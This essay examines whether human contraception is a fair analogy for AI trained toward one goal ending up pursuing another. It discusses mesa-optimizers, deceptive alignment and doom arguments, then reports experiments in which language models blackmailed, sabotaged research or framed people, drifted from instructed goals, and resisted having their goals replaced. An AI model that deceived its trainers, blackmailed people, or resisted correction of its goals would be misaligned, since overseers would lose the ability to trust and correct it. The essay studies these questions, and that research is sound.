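So far, fertility has fallen faster than they forecast. They expected it to fall from 2.52 in 2010–15 to 2.21 in the 2090s, but the UN's estimate for 2024 was already 2.25. This shows how quickly other causes can outweigh an effect of 0.3 children in thirty years. It does not refute the idea of selection, since they applied their equation only to countries at the end of the transition, and just 21 had reached that stage. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick analysed 236 countries since 1950 and found that country-specific trends were falling in 219 of them and levelling off in none.

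Collins and Page's forecast assumes that no new way of life or change in conditions will push fertility down again, though they mention that robotics and very attractive virtual reality might. They discuss a model by Kolk and colleagues in which a low-fertility way of life spreads quickly, but people who still prefer large families slowly come to outnumber the rest. In that model, fertility recovers unless new low-fertility ways of life keep appearing. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* found a rebound highly plausible but said the forecast made many strong assumptions.

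Some of the evidence for inheritance is also weaker than it looks. Collins and Page cite a Danish study of people born in 1968 and 1969. The 8.8 per cent who had four or more siblings accounted for 15.1 per cent of the group's births by the end of 1994. But nobody in the group was older than 26 by then, so the difference may partly be because people from large families had children earlier, rather than more children in total.

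Hanson later became more doubtful. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, another post on his blog, he found it suspicious that selection was supposed to reverse the decline now, when it had not visibly reversed the declines of ancient Greece and Rome or the falling fertility of the last few centuries. He also cites a 2022 paper in *Demography* which argues that inherited family size does not guarantee growth. Suppose that women in a religious community average three children, about half of them daughters, and that only 60 per cent of the daughters keep to the community's habits. Each mother then leaves an average of 0.9 daughters who live as she did, and the community shrinks unless outsiders join. One of the two researchers behind the 2019 forecast replied under the post that the question was fair, but that anyone who expects a long decline must explain how culture can keep overcoming an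 effect that builds up in every generation.

If selection raises birth rates again, it won't necessarily give people the goal of spreading their genes. Commenters under Cannell's essay suggested that selection might favour people who love having children, or men who forget to use condoms. Neither group needs to care about genetic fitness. Such a rise would still count against Tegmark's conclusion that feelings have replaced genes as the ultimate authority over human behaviour, because selection would have changed the feelings.

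## Whether the comparison carries over to AI

Writers on AI use birth control to support two different arguments. The first is that training an AI towards a goal may not produce an AI that wants that goal, just as natural selection favoured people who reproduced but did not produce people who want above all to reproduce. Tegmark's argument is about an AI that holds its designers' goal but discards it after coming to understand itself. The argument about training is now more familiar, and most critics of the evolutionary comparison have that one in mind.

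### The argument about training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, but the cap isn't trying to do anything. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system.

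Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in whatever direction improves its score. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches for good parameters, and it may produce a network that is also an optimizer, such as one that makes plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. Developers choose the objective for training, but nobody specifies the learned optimizer's own objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores.

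Suppose developers train an agent to find doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things will get the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that looks for red things will find its way around as well as before, but it will go to the red objects instead of the doors.

In the paper's comparison with biology, evolution corresponds to gradient descent and human brains are the learned optimizers. Plants follow heuristics, but people make plans, so they can do things that are new in evolutionary history, such as building computers. Some of those plans score very badly by evolution's standard, and Hubinger and colleagues call a decision not to have children "a possible example". They caution in a footnote that they "do not expect" the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it to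 explain the concepts and, to some extent, as an existence proof, a single case that shows something is possible.

Later writers often leave the warning out. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of undergraduate lecture notes, Hanada (2026) calls humans "a famous example" of a learned optimizer whose objectives differ from its training objective. Hanada cites contraception and the taste for sweet food without the warning.

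Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely much more on the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine two aliens trying to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One alien expects humans to care only about inclusive fitness, and so to have sex only when it leads to children. The second expects them to have many drives that used to go along with fitness, and to keep them even after they understand what fitness is. The second alien turns out to be right, since humans use contraception and the calorie-free sweetener sucralose.

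AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) draws a parallel with AI training, in which developers reward outward signs of helpfulness, such as people's approval, because they can't put a wish to be helpful directly into a model. An AI with more power than it had in training might find that the best way to get approval is to drug people. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours.

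The book could have used a real example from machine learning. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment with a game called CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin, which they always put at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin.

Birth control and CoinRun both show that a mind or program can end up pursuing something other than what it was selected for. They don't show that this nearly always happens, or that the resulting goal will be alien. Evolution also gave most people a strong love of their own children, which is fairly close to what it selected for.

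In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Robin Hanson objects that the book's argument applies to any descendants who change through selection or training, including human ones. By the same reasoning, we could not predict what they will want and should expect them to kill anyone weaker. A commenter replied that random changes to an engine's design will break it, but knowledgeable changes might not. That is a reasonable answer, but it means a lot depends on how much control developers have over what training produces.

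### How training differs from evolution

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks AI developers have far more control than evolution did. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues mainly against the prediction that AI will suddenly become much more capable and that alignment methods will fail at the same moment, but its objection also applies to the birth-control analogy. Evolution adjusts genomes. A genome builds a brain with a reward system, and the brain learns from those rewards for a lifetime. Assuming two brain updates a second and a generation of twenty years, Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each one that evolution makes to the genome. Evolution does not correct a person who is learning to want the wrong things during that lifetime. On this account, it is unsurprising that people's wishes about sex and children have drifted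 away from inclusive fitness.

Pope also denies that modern people are like an AI that leaves training and enters the real world. People who use the pill have learned from birth in a world that contains it, so Pope regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs on different data. But the CoinRun AI was a single system that learned in one setting and failed in another, which makes it a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares than birth control.

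Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, make a similar objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing that an organism learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a network. They think human learning is a closer parallel to AI training than evolution is. A child raised where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably grow up to agree, and they write that in such cases you "do get what you train for."

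Upbringing is a better comparison than evolution, but it is less reassuring than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Children raised in a strict religion often keep it, but some leave.

Developers can also choose what a model learns from. The obvious remedy in CoinRun is to put the coin in different places during training, so that only an AI that goes for the coin scores well. By contrast, condoms did not exist in the Pleistocene, so natural selection could not favour humans who ignored them.

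Another disagreement is about how far testing can help. Barnett and colleagues say that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this stops working once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, because the methods then have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to spend some time in that middle range, where people can still notice problems and correct them.

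Relying on tests to reveal an AI's goals assumes that an AI which would misbehave later also misbehaves during testing. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case where it wouldn't, which they call deceptive alignment. A learned optimizer with a different objective from the one it is trained on might understand what training rewards and do that for the time being to further its own objective. Developers could then learn little about that objective from its good test results.

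Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent is very different from natural selection, but think this makes things worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes and has to produce a whole brain. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and the simplest way for so few genes to make them look that way was often to make them really be good friends. A model trained by gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it needs that simple solution less. It can learn to predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as someone can predict what a drunk will say without drinking.

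This is a good reason not to assume that AI will pick up human kindness along with human language, but it also weakens the argument from birth control. If the two processes are so different that we can learn little about AI from human friendship, it is hard to see why we could learn much more from human contraception. The supplement itself advises readers to use biological analogies with care.

A pessimist called Doomimir gives a shorter defence in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue. He admits that evolution and AI training differ but says the moral still holds, because evolution is our only example of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. That is fair if the moral is only that strong selection for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. It doesn't justify predictions about what a particular company's training will produce, because those depend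 on the details in which training and evolution differ.

### Failed adoption and failed retention

In all these cases, the AI never acquires the goal its developers intended. Tegmark would call this a failure of goal adoption, whereas he uses birth control to illustrate a failure of goal retention.

Birth control is a poor example of an agent losing its goals. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, people on the pill never had the goal of spreading their genes, so they couldn't have lost it. Learning about evolution also doesn't seem to make people give up the goals they do have. A woman who reads that a mother's love evolved because it helped to spread genes doesn't usually love her son any less. If anything, contraception fits Omohundro's argument that agents protect their existing goals, since couples use it to get more of what they already wanted.

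For an AI, it matters what corresponds to human feelings, which Tegmark's analogy does not specify. If developers succeed in making an AI care about people, that care corresponds to the mother's love for her son, and learning that engineers put it there is no obvious reason for the AI to give it up. If they fail, and the AI cares about something else that happened to score well in training, it may disregard its designers' wishes much as people on the pill disregard their genes, but it would not be abandoning a goal it once had. Understanding what its designers wanted could still make such an AI more dangerous, because it could pretend to want the same thing.

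Tegmark's own list includes a better example than contraception, the monk who feels sexual desire but remains celibate. The monk is overriding an urge that is really his. Someone who takes a drug to dull their appetite goes further and weakens the urge itself. Both are closer than contraception to Tegmark's robot built by ants, which finds a way around its urge to protect them. So people do sometimes turn against their own drives, and they may do so after thinking hard about them.

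Even so, the monk gives up sex for something he cares about more, such as his devotion to God, and the person taking the drug wants to be healthy or thin. Tegmark's robot is likewise interested in questions that ants can't comprehend. An AI would need a competing motive like these to override its concern for people. It might well have one, since developers train models to do many things at once, and curiosity that began as a subgoal could perhaps become a goal in its own right. But an AI that had only the goal its designers intended would have no competing motive.

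Tegmark's story of the AI that tries to get souls into heaven avoids this difficulty. That AI needs no competing motive to give up its goal, because it discovers that there are no souls to save. The story is a stronger argument than the birth-control analogy against the claim that an AI is guaranteed to keep its goals, and it doesn't depend on evolution.

### Experiments on language models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of goal adoption in its Claude models. The researchers placed the models in fictional dilemmas where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well, the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in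 the training examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. It fell to about 1 per cent when the researchers nearly tripled that training, to about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of quite different material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated check of its behaviour, whereas training on near-copies of the test had not reduced misbehaviour on separate audits. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have. This cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

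These results give both sides some support. Training the model on thousands of examples of good behaviour barely improved its conduct in almost identical situations, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But the researchers noticed this and tried other data, some of which worked far better and also improved its conduct in unfamiliar situations. Barnett and colleagues describe this sort of correction, which has no equivalent in evolution. Kutasov and colleagues caution that Claude might still act harmfully in situations their tests don't cover.

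Research on goal drift, a gradual change in the goal a system pursues, is more relevant to retention. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four language models manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. They instructed each model either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions, then used news articles and emails to push it toward the other goal. They compared each run with one that had no such pressure. A model that put 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that fit its assigned goal without pressure, and 60 per cent with it, would have a drift score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

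All four models drifted to some degree. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Instructions that emphasized the goal reduced drift a good deal, and the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Models seem to drift partly because they become more likely to continue patterns in a text as it gets longer.

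In another version, the models first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making money that would later help to cut emissions. The longer they pursued it, the more they drifted from the original goal afterwards. Arike and colleagues treat this as a possible early sign of "intrinsification", in which a subgoal becomes permanent and displaces the goal it was meant to serve. The model would then have failed to retain its original goal rather than rebelled against it.

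In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with models released in 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave these models the record of an older model, GPT-4o mini, that had already drifted, and asked them to continue from there. Several drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. The models that drifted had apparently copied the older model's behavior, which is very different from examining a goal and finding it banal.

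Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied conflict between motives in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents twelve tasks and an instruction to put one value above another, such as efficiency above security, and added code comments in favour of the opposite priority. GPT-5 mini obeyed the efficiency instruction at first, but by the ninth task was breaking it in all ten runs. It drifted far less when the instruction favoured security. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either instruction in that test, though Haiku drifted towards privacy and security in other tests.

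GPT-5 mini's behaviour is a little like the monk's, in that one motive overrode another. But the overridden goal was a line in the model's instructions, and the one that overrode it was probably a value the model had learned in training. If designers' goals are the ones they train into a model, this looks more like following those goals than subverting them.

Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports the experiment most like Tegmark's self-improving machine. In 54 runs, six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with a blank prompt. Depending on the run, Stroganov asked the model to improve itself, make itself happier, or do whatever it liked. The two Claude models always chose when to stop, while GPT-4o did so in only 11 per cent of its runs and went through more than 100 versions in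 one run. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in all six models' prompts, even after many revisions.

This is mild evidence against the idea that repeated self-revision erodes values. However, Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and rewriting a prompt does not change a model's trained parameters. The prompts also started blank, so they contained no designer's goal for a model to discard.

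There is also some evidence that a model may act to preserve the values it already has. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models to identify with their goals, which made the models 8 percentage points more likely to reject a hypothetical proposal to replace those goals.

No experiment appears to have tested Tegmark's claim that an AI may subvert its goal once it understands itself. Researchers would need a model whose behaviour in unfamiliar situations clearly shows that it holds a goal. They would then have to let it learn how it came to have that goal and give it a real opportunity to drop it. Training on documents about Claude's constitution comes closest in one respect, because the documents describe what the model's makers want it to be, and the model behaved better after the training. But the researchers used those documents to instil the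 goal, so the result doesn't show what a model would do if it learned the origin of a goal it already had.
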